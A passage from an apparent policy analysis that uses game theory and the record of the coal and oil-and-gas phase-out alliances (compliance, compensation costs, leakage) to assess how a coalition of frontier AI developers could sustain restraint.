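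Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested cooperation in groups of ten whose members could pay to avert a loss that would hit them all. Cooperation was almost assured when players knew how much the group had to contribute, but it collapsed when they didn't. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Their theory implied a dividing line like the one between four and five possible numbers in the example, and the players' behaviour changed sharply around it.

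In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, another laboratory study, every group succeeded when players knew the threshold. Groups did worst when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Early signals that players were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly helped.

In these experiments, people played for modest sums under rules they all understood. Governments differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose, and they may not believe the same forecast. Real negotiations would probably be harder, even with a known threshold.

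### Which kind of problem AI restraint is

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them, by whose efforts determine the outcome. Some, such as slowing climate change, depend on the sum of all efforts. Others depend on the weakest effort. Polio, for example, will disappear only if every country stops it, so one failed state can undo the work of all the others. Others need only a single best effort, such as one country building a system that deflects an asteroid.

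Coal is a sum problem, and so are AI harms such as fraud. Loss of control is closer to a weakest-effort problem because one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe however careful the others were, as in the earlier example of five developers.

The comparison with polio is imperfect because polio can survive in any country, while only a few companies can build a frontier model. A coalition against loss of control can ignore most of the world for now, though it will need more developers to join as training costs fall. Some of the work is a best-effort problem, since if one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to control advanced systems, every developer can use it.

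Free-riding also works differently in a weakest-effort problem. A country that keeps burning coal still benefits when other countries cut their emissions, but a developer that builds an uncontrollable model destroys the safety created by its rivals' restraint, for itself as well as for them. It therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, provided it believes that its own model is dangerous.

### A developer that fears its own model

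Suppose racing ahead is worth 10 to a developer, but if any developer races, a disaster costs each of them 30. If all hold back, each gets 0. A developer that races alone gets 10 − 30 = −20, so it would rather hold back. But if a rival is going to race anyway, holding back gives −30 and racing gives −20, so it races too. Economists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, in which a promise to cooperate is worth keeping as long as others keep theirs.

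With these numbers, a developer holds back if it sees at least a one in three chance that all its rivals will. With two rivals, it has to be about 58% sure that each one will hold back, assuming they decide independently. With five rivals it has to be 80% sure of each, and with 19 it has to be 94% sure. The small number of leading developers makes restraint easier to sustain.

The result changes if the developer trusts its own safety work and fears only its rivals' models, because racing then gives it 10 more than holding back, whatever the others do. Every developer that thinks this way races, and if their confidence is misplaced, they all end up at −20 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the pollution example. A developer also has reason to race if it accepts that its model is dangerous but puts the chance of disaster below one in three, because the expected loss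 is then less than the 10 it gains.

Much of the disagreement over whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma is about how dangerous the companies think their own models are. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems, treats races to build more capable models as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls AI development a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is better for each developer whatever its rivals do, and every developer would still prefer that all held back. The first condition fails if a developer strongly fears its own model.

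Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's call to slow down. Their support suggests that they take the danger seriously, but it does not show that any of them thinks their own company's next model is likely to cause a disaster, since each may mostly fear the other companies.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a more realistic version in which two firms choose their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the more advanced firm's models get further ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The paper compares racing with pacing, which means letting capability rise only as fast as safety does.

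The outcome depends on how fast the risk of disaster builds up while firms race. In one example, a firm's profit rises at a rate of 2 as its own capability advances and falls at a rate of 1 as its rival's does, while safety moves at half the top speed of development. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, restraint cannot last and the firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Above 1, a firm's best reply to a rival that always races is no longer to race too, because even a short pause avoids enough risk to be worth the lost ground. These rates are relative to one another and do not correspond to years.

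If safety research moves at nine tenths of top speed, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms then lose little growth by pacing. Funding safety research could therefore make an agreement easier to reach as well as make models safer. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, but note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about harm to the public. They think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, where military advantage would be part of the reward for racing.

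Restraint also depends on seeing what rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can hide new models for a while, pacing lasts at middling levels of risk only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before anyone reacts. At high risk, pacing lasts however long the delay is.

Dasdan gives a simpler rule for repeated games in which members cooperate until they detect cheating, and then stop for good. Write G for the gain from cheating once, v for what cooperation is worth in each round, ψ for the chance of detection, and δ for how much a player values the next round relative to this one. Cooperation lasts if (1 − δ)G ≤ δψv. With G = 10, v = 5 and δ = 0.8, the chance of detection must be at least 50%. If a developer thinks one successful sprint would put it ahead for good, later rounds hardly matter to it, so its δ is close to zero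 and no level of inspection is enough by itself.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real developers don't know exactly how far safety research has progressed or how far ahead of it they are. An AI coalition therefore resembles the laboratory groups that faced an unknown threshold.

An unknown threshold can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer gains 10 from each increase in capability and loses 30 if there is a disaster. If it knew that the fifth increase would cause the disaster, it would stop after the fourth. If the danger is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten increases, the first has a one in ten chance of causing disaster. The expected loss is 3 and the gain is 10, so the developer goes ahead. Each harmless increase leaves fewer places where the danger could lie, so the risk at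 the next one rises. The developer stops after seven, when that risk reaches one in three and the expected loss equals the gain. At the start, this plan has a 70% chance of causing the disaster, and the developer's calculation leaves out the harm to everybody else.

Rivals can work this out too, and each will expect the others to keep going. If each increase looks fairly safe on its own, that is enough for an agreement to fail, even if no rival is reckless or dishonest.

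A coalition could narrow the range of uncertainty, since small uncertainty did much less damage in the experiments than large uncertainty. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would narrow it, and so would agreement among governments on what counts as a warning sign. It would also help if the most worried developers committed early and publicly, like the players who signalled early.

Alternatively, members could agree on their own limit, such as a compute threshold, well below any level they think dangerous. Everyone would then know what counts as a breach. But a developer that slightly exceeded the limit would probably come to no harm, so fear of disaster would do little to keep members below it, and the coalition would need its own penalties.

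## Which fossil fuel commitments held

The coal and oil alliances impose no penalties, so the only way to judge their members' promises is by what governments did afterwards. A commitment holds if the government meets it on time, it survives a change of government or a jump in fuel prices, and it achieves something that would not have happened anyway.

Additionality is the hardest of these to check. Suppose a country promises to close its ten coal plants by 2030 and does so. Six were old and losing money, and their owners would have closed them by then anyway. The other four would each have run for ten more years and emitted 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The government kept its word, but the promise avoided 160 million tonnes, not the 400 million implied by counting all ten plants.

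### Coal plants that closed on schedule

Britain closed its last coal plant on 30 September 2024, according to the Powering Past Coal Alliance. The government had promised in 2015 to end coal power by 2025, and later brought the deadline forward by a year. The promise held through five changes of prime minister, the last of which brought another party to power. During the gas crisis of 2022, the government kept a few old coal units on standby for the winter but did not change the deadline.

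Britain's promise to end coal power added much less than this record suggests. Coal supplied almost 40% of British electricity in 2012 and less than 2% in 2020, according to *Initial assessment of global progress on multilateral power sector commitments* (2024), a review by the British evaluation firm Itad. Its share had already fallen to about 7% when Britain helped launch the coal alliance in 2017. The usual explanation is the growth of wind power and a tax on power companies' carbon emissions, introduced in 2013, which made coal more expensive to burn than gas.

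Finland and Portugal met their coal commitments early. The Salmisaari plant in Helsinki closed in April 2025, cutting coal to less than 1% of Finland's power generation four years before the national deadline. Portugal stopped burning coal for power in 2021, ahead of its original 2030 deadline. The alliance attributes Finland's speed to clear policies and to wind power, which replaced coal faster than the government had expected.

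Canada wrote its promise into federal regulations, which from 2030 require every coal unit to meet an emissions limit it cannot reach without carbon capture. Hoppe and Scheewel calculate that coal's share of Canadian electricity has fallen by 0.7 percentage points a year since 2017, exactly the pace needed to reach zero by 2030. Alberta, once the largest user, stopped using coal power in 2024. But Saskatchewan's government announced in 2025 that it would keep its coal plants running beyond 2030, so Canada has yet to face the hardest part of enforcing the rules.

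### Germany's law and two energy shocks

Germany is closing coal plants faster than its law requires, but the law's 2038 end date is later than the alliance's. The law also limits how much coal capacity may remain in each year before then. In September 2026 the grid regulator announced that it would force no closures that year because owners had already shut enough plants to bring capacity below the limit for 2029 (Collins and Wettengel, 2026, *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed*). Until 2023, owners could bid in auctions for state payments to close early.

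The alliance's declaration points to 2030 as the coal exit date for a country like Germany. The German government that took office in 2021 wanted to move the exit to 2030 but never changed the law. Coal's share of German electricity has fallen by 2.1 percentage points a year since 2017, and meeting the 2030 date would have required a fall of 2.9 points a year.

Russia's cuts in gas supply in 2022 tested several members' commitments to phase out coal. Germany let coal plants return from reserve until spring 2024, and the Netherlands lifted a cap on how much power its coal plants could produce. Both temporarily burned more coal but kept their phase-out dates. Greece delayed its date from 2023 to 2028, while the Netherlands, Finland and Portugal moved theirs earlier over the years.

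A promise to stop burning coal by a distant date is easy to keep through a crisis because it does not limit how much a country burns in the meantime. That flexibility probably saved several promises in 2022, but it allowed extra emissions. The Iran war began a second test. It has raised demand for both clean energy and coal, according to Canary Media's *The Iran war pushed countries toward clean energy — and coal*. In Germany, the war has revived the debate about bringing coal plants back from reserve to ease power prices.

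### What governments paid to close coal

Germany's closures were also expensive. In *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024) collected every national promise to end coal power by a given date and every public payment to those who would lose by it. They found 43 countries with such promises and 24 with compensation policies. The planned payments total about $209 billion (range $163–258 billion), and five countries account for about nine tenths of that.

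| | Promised end of coal power | Compensation | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2030 | $66 billion | Its own budget, plus the EU |
| Indonesia | 2040s | $55 billion, of which $9 billion committed | Foreign donors |
| Vietnam | 2040s | $43 billion, of which $7 billion committed | Foreign donors |
| Poland | 2049 | $15 billion | Carbon and electricity revenues, plus the EU |
| South Korea | 2050 | $12 billion | Its own budget |

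Every country that promised to close a large fleet of coal plants well before they wore out also promised compensation. Twenty countries with small fleets and little or no mining promised to phase out coal and paid no compensation.

The researchers measured ambition much as Jewell and colleagues had, by comparing promised closures with the ages at which plants normally close. Compensation ranged from $29 to $46 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided and averaged $37.50, which is within the range of the EU's carbon price over the previous five years. In their regressions, avoided emissions predicted the size of the payments better than national wealth, the strength of the coal industry or access to foreign money.

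The study shows that ambitious promises and large payments are correlated, but not that the payments made the promises possible. Some governments may have overpaid, as critics have said of Germany's payments to coal companies. The cost per tonne also depends on the assumption that plants would otherwise have closed at normal ages. If cheap wind and solar would have closed German plants early anyway, the payments avoided fewer tonnes than the study calculated. The study also assumed that Germany would exit coal in 2030, and a later exit would avoid even less.

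Payments went mainly to those who could block a coal closure. Excluding donor deals with poorer countries, 65% of the money was for developing coal regions and 23% for coal companies. Direct support for workers, such as retraining and unemployment pay, made up 6%, and only four countries offered any.

Most of the foreign money is still uncertain. Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa signed Just Energy Transition Partnerships, in which richer countries offer finance in return for a faster move away from coal. Nacke and colleagues value these deals at $107 billion if they run their full term, but donors had committed only $25 billion. Without the rest, the world total falls from $209 billion to $127 billion. The United States, one of ten donors, withdrew in March 2025 (Reuters, *US withdrawing from plan to help major polluters move from coal*, 2025; ESG Dive).

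Paying China and India at the same rate would cost far more. To keep warming to 2°C, the two countries would have to avoid about 64 billion tonnes of emissions from coal power. At $37.50 a tonne, that comes to $2.4 trillion. For 1.5°C the cost would be $3.2 trillion, about 15 times all the compensation that governments have planned so far. Spread over the phase-out, the yearly payments would roughly equal all the official development aid that rich countries gave in 2021. The researchers add that expecting payment could encourage a government to keep building coal plants.

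An AI coalition would find it much harder to work out a fair payment. Coal plants have a known age, output and market value. An AI company's loss from holding back a model depends on future profits, which the company and the coalition would estimate very differently.

### Public and private money for coal abroad

Governments have found it easier to stop paying for other countries' coal plants than to close their own. In 2021 the G7 agreed to stop funding coal abroad, and China promised to build no new coal plants overseas. That October the G20 leaders committed to ending international public finance for new coal power without carbon capture by the end of the year. The G20 Research Group, which checks whether members keep their summit commitments, treats this one as politically rather than legally binding.

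At the Glasgow conference in November, about 40 governments and public banks made a broader promise to stop new public finance for nearly all fossil fuel projects abroad by the end of 2022. By IISD's count, they provided roughly $5 billion in fossil fuel finance in 2023, about two thirds below their yearly average for 2019–2021.

A government can keep a promise to stop financing coal plants abroad by refusing to sign new loans. Its own power supply is unaffected, and the jobs at stake at home are mostly in exporting companies. Part of the fall in this financing would have happened without the promises. SEforALL (2021), an organisation that works on access to energy, noted a month before the G20 summit that global investment in coal plants was already declining.

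The G20's promise did not cover private money, although Japanese and Western banks and investors were major funders of coal power abroad. The coal alliance does ask its financial members to restrict such funding, and its record here has drawn the sharpest criticism. Keating reported in *'Not fit for purpose'* (2021) that campaigners had called the alliance a "smokescreen" for greenwashing. They said its financial members were cutting ties with coal too slowly, and that Britain, a co-chair, was setting a bad example by considering a new coal mine in Cumbria.

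The criticism of the mine was politically fair, but the mine did not break the alliance's promise, which covers only electricity, because it was meant to supply steelmakers. The criticism about finance was more serious because it concerned what the members had signed up to do. Weak coal policies were common among asset managers at the time. In April 2021, fewer than half of the large asset managers that campaigners assessed had a public policy for leaving coal, and many of those policies allowed exceptions.

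The alliance has since rewritten its rules for financial members. According to the Powering Past Coal Alliance's *Private finance*, members should now adopt a policy on coal, press the companies they fund to meet clear deadlines, and set aside money for closing plants. This makes sense because early closures need financing, but it also makes members harder to check. A bank that lends to a coal company may be helping it to shut its plants or to keep them open, and outsiders would need to see the terms of the loan to know which.

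### New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand broke its promise openly. Its parliament banned new offshore oil and gas exploration in 2018, but the government elected in October 2023 pressed on with repeal despite a warning from the Beyond Oil & Gas Alliance. According to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025), the climate minister, Simon Watts, told a reporter in 2024 that he did not expect the country to have to leave the alliance.

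New Zealand's parliament reopened offshore oil and gas exploration on 31 July 2025, weeks after the country became the first to leave the alliance (Oil Change International, *New Zealand government overturns ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration*). A year later the government awarded the first new offshore permit (Schuler 2026, *New Zealand Awards First New Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration Permit*).

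New Zealand seems to have faced few consequences abroad for leaving. Watts said he had received no negative feedback from other countries, RNZ reported. The foreign ministry had advised that repeal probably breached the country's trade agreements with Britain and the European Union, according to Greenpeace's *New Zealand first country to back out*. A trade agreement gives other governments stronger threats than an alliance does, but New Zealand went ahead with the repeal despite the advice.

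The reversal may not last either. The final count of the 2026 election, published on 27 November, left the ruling coalition without a majority, and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needs the support of the small, centrist Opportunity Party, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). An oil company with a new permit now has to consider that a later parliament could close exploration again.

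The United States has abandoned its coal promise but has not left the Powering Past Coal Alliance. It joined in December 2023 with six other countries, according to the alliance's *The United States heads a group of countries making new commitments*. The Trump administration took office 13 months later and has ordered several coal plants to stay open past their closing dates.

*US will stand alone outside world's climate treaty*, a statement from the Sustainable Energy and Environment Coalition, a group of Democrats in Congress, lists the administration's other reversals in 2025: it left the Paris Agreement, cancelled its pledges to climate funds, dismantled pollution rules and financed large fossil fuel projects. In January 2026 the administration announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the UN climate treaty and the UN's panel of climate scientists, according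 to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*.

Hoppe and Scheewel still counted the United States as a member of the coal alliance in June 2026. The federal government never joined the oil and gas alliance, though California and Washington State joined on their own.

The oil and gas alliance set a clear condition and held New Zealand to it, while the coal alliance has kept the United States as a member even though its government is working against the declaration. The coal alliance's membership total is therefore a poor measure of how many promises are still in force. However, expelling the United States would probably not have closed any plants, and membership might make it easier for a later president to take up the promise again.

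### How much the alliances themselves achieved

Two assessments have tried to measure the alliances' results. One, by Itad, reviewed 23 international initiatives on electricity, using mainly what each had published about itself. It rated each initiative's progress and the reliability of its evidence. The coal alliance did well on progress, with published evidence of real changes in the power sector, but it gave little detail on how it had gathered or assessed its results. For the oil and gas alliance, Itad found no progress report and evidence only of activities, such as new members and a fund for poorer countries.

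Much of the coal alliance's evidence came from Powering Past Coal Alliance (2022), a report written to showcase members' actions. It included the fall in the number of countries considering new coal plants, from 66 in 2015 to 34. That count starts two years before the alliance formed and includes countries that never joined. Itad also warned that a lack of evidence does not mean members made no progress, since secretariats depend on their member governments for both money and information.

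Hoppe and Scheewel judged the coal alliance's institutional robustness "relatively high" after rating it on matters such as staffing, openness, monitoring and whether it holds members to their targets. But they think it avoided few emissions in its early years, and they note that some members, such as New Zealand and Norway, do not mention a coal phase-out in their latest national climate plans. They see large potential if more countries join. One study they cite estimates that an early coal exit by all members would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2030, and an exit by every country would avoid 3.8 billion.

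Their figures on coal's share of electricity allow a rough test of how much difference membership makes. The needed change is the number of percentage points by which a country's share would have had to fall each year, at a steady pace from 2017, to reach zero by 2030 in the OECD or by 2040 elsewhere.

| | Actual change, 2017–2025 (percentage points a year) | Needed change |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | | |
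| Netherlands | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| Germany | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| Spain | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| South Korea | −1.8 | −3.5 |
| United States | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| United Kingdom | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| **Outsiders** | | |
| Australia | −2.3 | −4.7 |
| China | −1.6 | −2.9 |
| India | −0.7 | −3.3 |
| Japan | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Vietnam | +1.7 | −1.5 |

Hoppe and Scheewel compare ten members with ten outsiders. The members had a simple average fall of 1.4 points a year and the outsiders 0.3, a gap of 1.1. But all ten members belong to the OECD, while most of the outsiders are poorer countries with fast-growing demand. The gap shrinks to 0.6 if the members are compared only with the three outsiders in the OECD (Australia, Japan and Turkey), whose average fall was 0.8. Three countries are too few for a firm estimate, and Australia and Japan differ greatly.

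Even the smaller gap overstates the alliance's effect. South Korea joined in November 2025, so membership can explain almost none of the fall in its coal share. Nearly all of the American fall came before the United States joined, during years when shale gas, wind and solar were cheap, and part of it came during Donald Trump's first presidency. Australia, which has not joined, cut coal's share faster than Germany, a member.

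The Government of Canada reports that coal power in OECD countries has halved since 2015, and that over 60% of coal capacity in the OECD and EU has either closed since 2010 or is on course to close in line with the Paris goals. This decline began before the alliance formed and occurred in both member and non-member countries. The alliance's contribution is easier to see in plans than in closures. The best example is Morocco's end date for coal, which is still well over a decade away.

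### Why some promises lasted

Cheap substitutes best explain which commitments held. Britain, Finland and Portugal had gas, wind or solar power ready to replace coal, and their promises held or finished early. New Zealand had banned exploration for more gas, but its existing fields were running down and power prices had jumped. Its government could cite an immediate shortage as a reason to drop the ban, and voters could see the cost of the promise in their bills.

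Laws slow a reversal but do not prevent it. The German law has outlasted two changes of chancellor and two energy shocks. New Zealand also had a law, but a new majority repealed it 21 months after the election. In those months the government had to defend the change in parliament and answer the alliance's warnings in public. No law backed the American promise to the alliance, so the administration could ignore it without a vote or an announcement.

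Compensation can turn opponents into supporters, or at least quiet them. Companies, unions and coal regions sat on the commission that proposed the end date for coal before Germany wrote its coal law, and all of them benefited. To undo the law, a later government would have to reopen a settlement those groups helped to write. The American and New Zealand governments sided with the producers instead. New Zealand offered $200 million of public money to encourage gas projects while it was repealing its ban.

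A secretariat helps mostly by making it clear when a member has broken its promise. Itad cites research in which climate initiatives with a dedicated secretariat performed 15% better than those without one. Well-supported initiatives are probably also more likely to attract a secretariat, so secretariats probably don't explain all of that difference. The oil and gas alliance had a secretariat, a precise rule and 20 months of talks with New Zealand, whose government still chose to leave.

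A promise to hold back frontier AI would resemble New Zealand's ban more than Britain's coal exit, because the party keeping it would give up something it still wanted and could not easily replace. It would also be quicker to break. New Zealand took nearly three years from the election to award its first new permit, and any drilling would come later. A developer could restart a paused training run within days, because the chips would still be in its data centres.

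## Leakage in coal, oil and gas

A coalition whose members keep all their promises can still achieve little if others burn the fuel that the members give up. The leakage rate is the share of the members' cut that this extra burning offsets. If members burn 100 tonnes less coal and others burn 30 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 30% and world coal use falls by only 70 tonnes.

Much of this happens through fuel prices. When members stop buying coal, it gets cheaper and other buyers use more. Industry can also move. A steelmaker that has to pay for its carbon emissions may close its plant and lose the business to a foreign rival that pays nothing. Fuel can also shift between sectors inside a member state, as when power stations stop burning coal and cement works burn more because it is cheaper. The UN climate panel's definition of leakage excludes that last shift, because it counts only the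 rise in emissions outside the countries that act.

### How prices cause leakage

Elasticities measure how strongly buyers and sellers react to prices. If the demand elasticity (e_d) is 0.3 and the supply elasticity (e_s) is 1, a 1% fall in price leads buyers to use 0.3% more and producers to sell 1% less. The symbol s stands for outsiders' share of world demand.

Suppose members cut their demand by a fixed amount. The price then falls until the market balances again. For each 1% that it falls, producers everywhere cut output by e_s percent of the world total, and outsiders increase their use by e_d·s percent of it. These two responses together must equal the members' cut. The outsiders' extra use is the leakage, so:

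leakage from a demand cut = e_d·s / (e_s + e_d·s)

If members cut production instead, the price rises. Now s is outsiders' share of world supply. For each 1% rise, outsiders produce e_s·s percent more and buyers everywhere use e_d percent less, so:

leakage from a supply cut = e_s·s / (e_d + e_s·s)

Suppose the world burns 1,000 units of coal, of which members burn 100. If members cut their use by 50, with e_d = 0.3 and e_s = 1, the price falls by about 4%. Producers sell 39 fewer units and outsiders burn 11 more, so leakage is about 21%. If members instead produced 100 units and cut production by 50, the price would rise by about 4%, outsiders would produce 37.5 more units, and leakage would be 75%.

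| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Outsiders' share | Leakage if members cut demand | Leakage if members cut supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 90% | 21% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 40% | 11% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 90% | 47% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 90% | 75% | 21% |

All these numbers are invented to illustrate what affects leakage. A demand cut works well when producers respond strongly to price and buyers weakly, and a supply cut works well in the opposite case. A bigger coalition leaks less, but in the first two rows, even when the coalition has 60% of world production, producers outside it replace more than half of its supply cut.

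*Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) cites surveys in which most estimates of leakage lie between 5% and 25%. The 21% in the example is near the top of that range. One study put leakage from the Kyoto Protocol at 22%, rising to 28% when the United States dropped out, which fits the idea that smaller coalitions leak more. Another study, which let firms open and close plants over the long term, found that leakage could reach 130%. Price changes alone cannot push leakage above 100% in the formulas, but moving a factory can if it burns more or dirtier fuel in its new location.

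These estimates are for policies that limit emissions, so they don't test the 75% figure for supply cuts. That figure is probably too high for some oil and gas. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) cites several studies in which limits on American extraction would reduce emissions substantially even after leakage.

The formulas also assume a single world market. China, India and the countries of south-east Asia, which are likely to burn the most coal in the 2040s, can each supply themselves, so a change in the world price may affect them less than the formulas imply.

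### What would happen if the coal alliance kept growing

Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2023) give the most detailed estimate of leakage from the coal alliance in *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum*. They linked a model of which countries would join to a model of the world's energy economy, so that each could affect the other.

The first model builds on the regression by Jewell and colleagues, in which coal's share of electricity and the quality of government best predicted membership. Bi and colleagues used income per person in place of the quality of government, since energy models already contain forecasts of income. If p is a country's chance of joining, x is coal's share of its electricity and y is its income per person, then:

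ln(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + β1·x + β2·y

The researchers fitted the three β values to governments' actual promises. A country becomes more likely to join as it gets richer and less likely as it depends more on coal.

The second model, REMIND, projects how the world will produce and use energy until 2100. It first simulates only the existing members ending coal power. The joining model then calculates each OECD country's chance of joining in 2025, and every country above a chosen cut-off becomes a member and stops using coal power by 2030. REMIND runs again with the larger alliance, which changes the price of coal and how much each country burns. In 2045 the joining model repeats the calculation for countries outside the OECD, with new members ending coal power by 2050, and REMIND runs a last time.

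Bi and colleagues tried three cut-offs for the chance of joining (95%, 50% and 5%) and three paths for coal investment after the COVID-19 pandemic. With a 50% cut-off and the middle investment path, 182 countries eventually join the alliance, including China. If governments had instead built more coal plants to revive their economies, 180 would join and China would stay out. Demand for coal has since kept rising, so the path with more coal plants looks closer to what happened.

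| | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Members' share of world coal power in 2020 | 82% | 36% |
| Cut in members' coal power, 2020–2100 | 38% | 24% |
| Share of that coal that others burn instead | 54% | 61% |
| Carbon leakage, counting all fuels | 54% | 76% |

These rates are much higher than most published estimates, and 85–90% of the leaked coal stays inside the alliance. With China as a member, for every 100 units of coal that members stop burning in power stations, they use about 46 to 49 more in industry and transport, while non-members use only 5 to 8 more. Non-members use less coal for electricity in this scenario, because they too turn it into liquid fuel or burn it in industry.

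The formula for a demand cut helps to explain this if s is the share of coal use that the promise leaves out, whoever burns it. Coal power made up about 60% of coal use in 2015, but only 16% between 2020 and 2100 in REMIND. Even an alliance with 82% of the world's coal power would therefore cover only about 13% of coal use over the century, leaving s at roughly 87%.

Cheaper coal causes only part of the leakage. Replacing coal plants makes electricity more expensive for a time, so members electrify cars and factories more slowly and keep using fuels. This effect is strongest when the alliance is small. If only existing members and near-certain joiners take part, carbon leakage reaches 237%, so the alliance increases global emissions. This leakage occurs mainly because slower adoption of electric cars keeps vehicles running on liquid fuel.

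In the model, members do little to spread clean power by making it cheaper. When China joins, wind and solar supply 93% of the energy that replaces members' coal after 2035, but wind and solar use in countries that stay out rises by less than 1%, with or without China. Coal leakage also makes the alliance harder to expand, because cheaper coal makes other countries more dependent on it and so less likely to join. Bi and colleagues estimate a roughly 2% chance that every country eventually joins, assuming climate policy otherwise stays as it is.

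Some of these results rest on doubtful assumptions. Much of the leaked coal goes into making liquid fuel for transport, an industry that is small today and would have to compete with electric cars. A review has criticised models of this kind for depending unrealistically on coal. Bi and colleagues reply that REMIND phases out coal more readily than the models reviewed, and that other models also project more coal use in industry and transport. Their warning about industry therefore seems more reliable than their warning about liquid fuel, and the exact leakage rates deserve little trust.

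The forecast of who would join was too optimistic. The main scenario gave 35 of the 38 OECD countries a more than 50% chance of joining by 2025, but Japan and Australia still have not joined. The model also assumes that members never leave and always meet their deadlines, which the Trump administration's orders to keep coal plants open have already contradicted.

### Widening the promise to all coal

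Leakage inside member states is easier to stop than leakage abroad, because members' own laws apply to the factories involved. Bi and colleagues tested a wider pledge covering all coal use, with ten extra years for steelmaking. If the same 182 countries took part, carbon leakage would fall from 54% to 20%. The remaining leakage would come from members burning more oil and gas instead of coal.

The wider promise also achieves far more of the extra cut in coal use needed to keep warming to 1.5°C. The researchers measured how much of that cut each version would leave undone.

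| | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Promise covers coal power only | 98.8% left undone | Over 100% |
| Promise covers all coal | 48% left undone | 70.5% |

The figure exceeds 100% because the extra coal plants built after the pandemic outweigh everything the alliance achieves. On average, ending all coal use in the countries likely to join phases out 30 times as much coal as ending coal power almost everywhere. Bi and colleagues conclude that the alliance should prioritize covering more sectors over recruiting more countries.

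That conclusion assumes that as many governments would sign the wider promise, and there is no evidence that they would. The joining model was fitted only to promises about electricity. Many governments would probably refuse the wider promise, because their first climate plans under the Paris Agreement imply that coal power would end by 2060 but other coal use would last through 2100. The researchers suspect that the Powering Past Coal Alliance limited itself to electricity partly to attract members. It has kept to that limit, and its call at the 2023 UN climate conference for other governments to phase out coal power did not mention steel or cement.

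### Cutting supply along with demand

A coalition can also prevent leakage by keeping the price of fuel steady. In the example above, suppose the members burn 100 units of coal and mine 100, then cut both by 50. The lower demand pushes the price down and the lower supply pushes it up by the same amount. Because the price stays the same, outsiders neither burn nor mine more, and world coal use falls by the full 50 units.

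Prest shows this effect in a general model and in a simulation of the world's oil and gas markets. The simulation combines an end to new drilling leases on American federal land with stricter fuel economy standards for cars. Prest argues that governments often reject limits on extraction because of leakage, yet rarely ask how much leakage their limits on consumption cause. Limits on extraction may also be easier to monitor, because there are far fewer producers than consumers.

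The best balance between cutting supply and cutting demand depends on the country. Prest cites a 2017 study by Fæhn and colleagues, which found that Norway's best policy would make about two thirds of its cuts in supply and one third in demand. Norway exports most of the oil and gas it produces, so it has far more production to cut than consumption.

Cutting both supply and demand could also make a treaty more stable. If members cut only their demand, fuel gets cheaper, and a country that leaves the treaty can buy more of it. Asheim and Harstad (2026), in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, show that this raises the reward for leaving, and that a self-enforcing treaty is strongest when it balances limits on both.

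Promises to cut future demand may also raise emissions before the deadline. If producers expect their customers to disappear by 2040, they have a reason to sell more now. Economists call this the green paradox. A limit on extraction applies directly to producers, so those in the countries that adopt it can't increase sales in this way.

The two existing alliances do little to offset each other's price effects, because the coal alliance limits the use of coal while the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance limits the supply of oil and gas.

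### Paying others to leave fuel in the ground

Harstad proposes that a coalition buy deposits in countries outside it and leave them unused. The cheapest deposits to buy are those just worth mining. Suppose coal sells for 100 a tonne and one foreign deposit costs 95 a tonne to mine. Its owner would earn 5 a tonne, while burning the coal would cost the coalition 30 a tonne in climate damage. Any payment between 5 and 30 a tonne leaves both sides better off.

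Such purchases can also stop leakage. Suppose the coalition buys every foreign deposit that costs between 85 and 115 to mine, then cuts its own production, and the world price rises to just below 115. Outsiders would normally respond by opening more expensive mines, but they have already sold those deposits. The coalition does not need to tax fuel use at home, so buyers pay the same price everywhere and factories have no reason to move. Harstad proves that, in his model, the result is as good as if every country had cooperated.

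Whether this makes more countries join depends on whom the coalition has to pay. Without trade in deposits, Harstad's model produces a stable coalition of only three countries. If the coalition must compensate each outsider in full, the number falls to two, because countries do better by staying out and collecting payment. If it needs to pay only the fuel producers, every country may join, provided demand responds much less to price than supply does.

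Harstad lists several practical obstacles. A government could sell a deposit and later nationalise it, so leasing might be safer than buying. Owners might search for new deposits to sell, or spend money to make their remaining deposits cheaper to mine. The coalition might put off paying. These problems would make real purchases less effective than those in the model.

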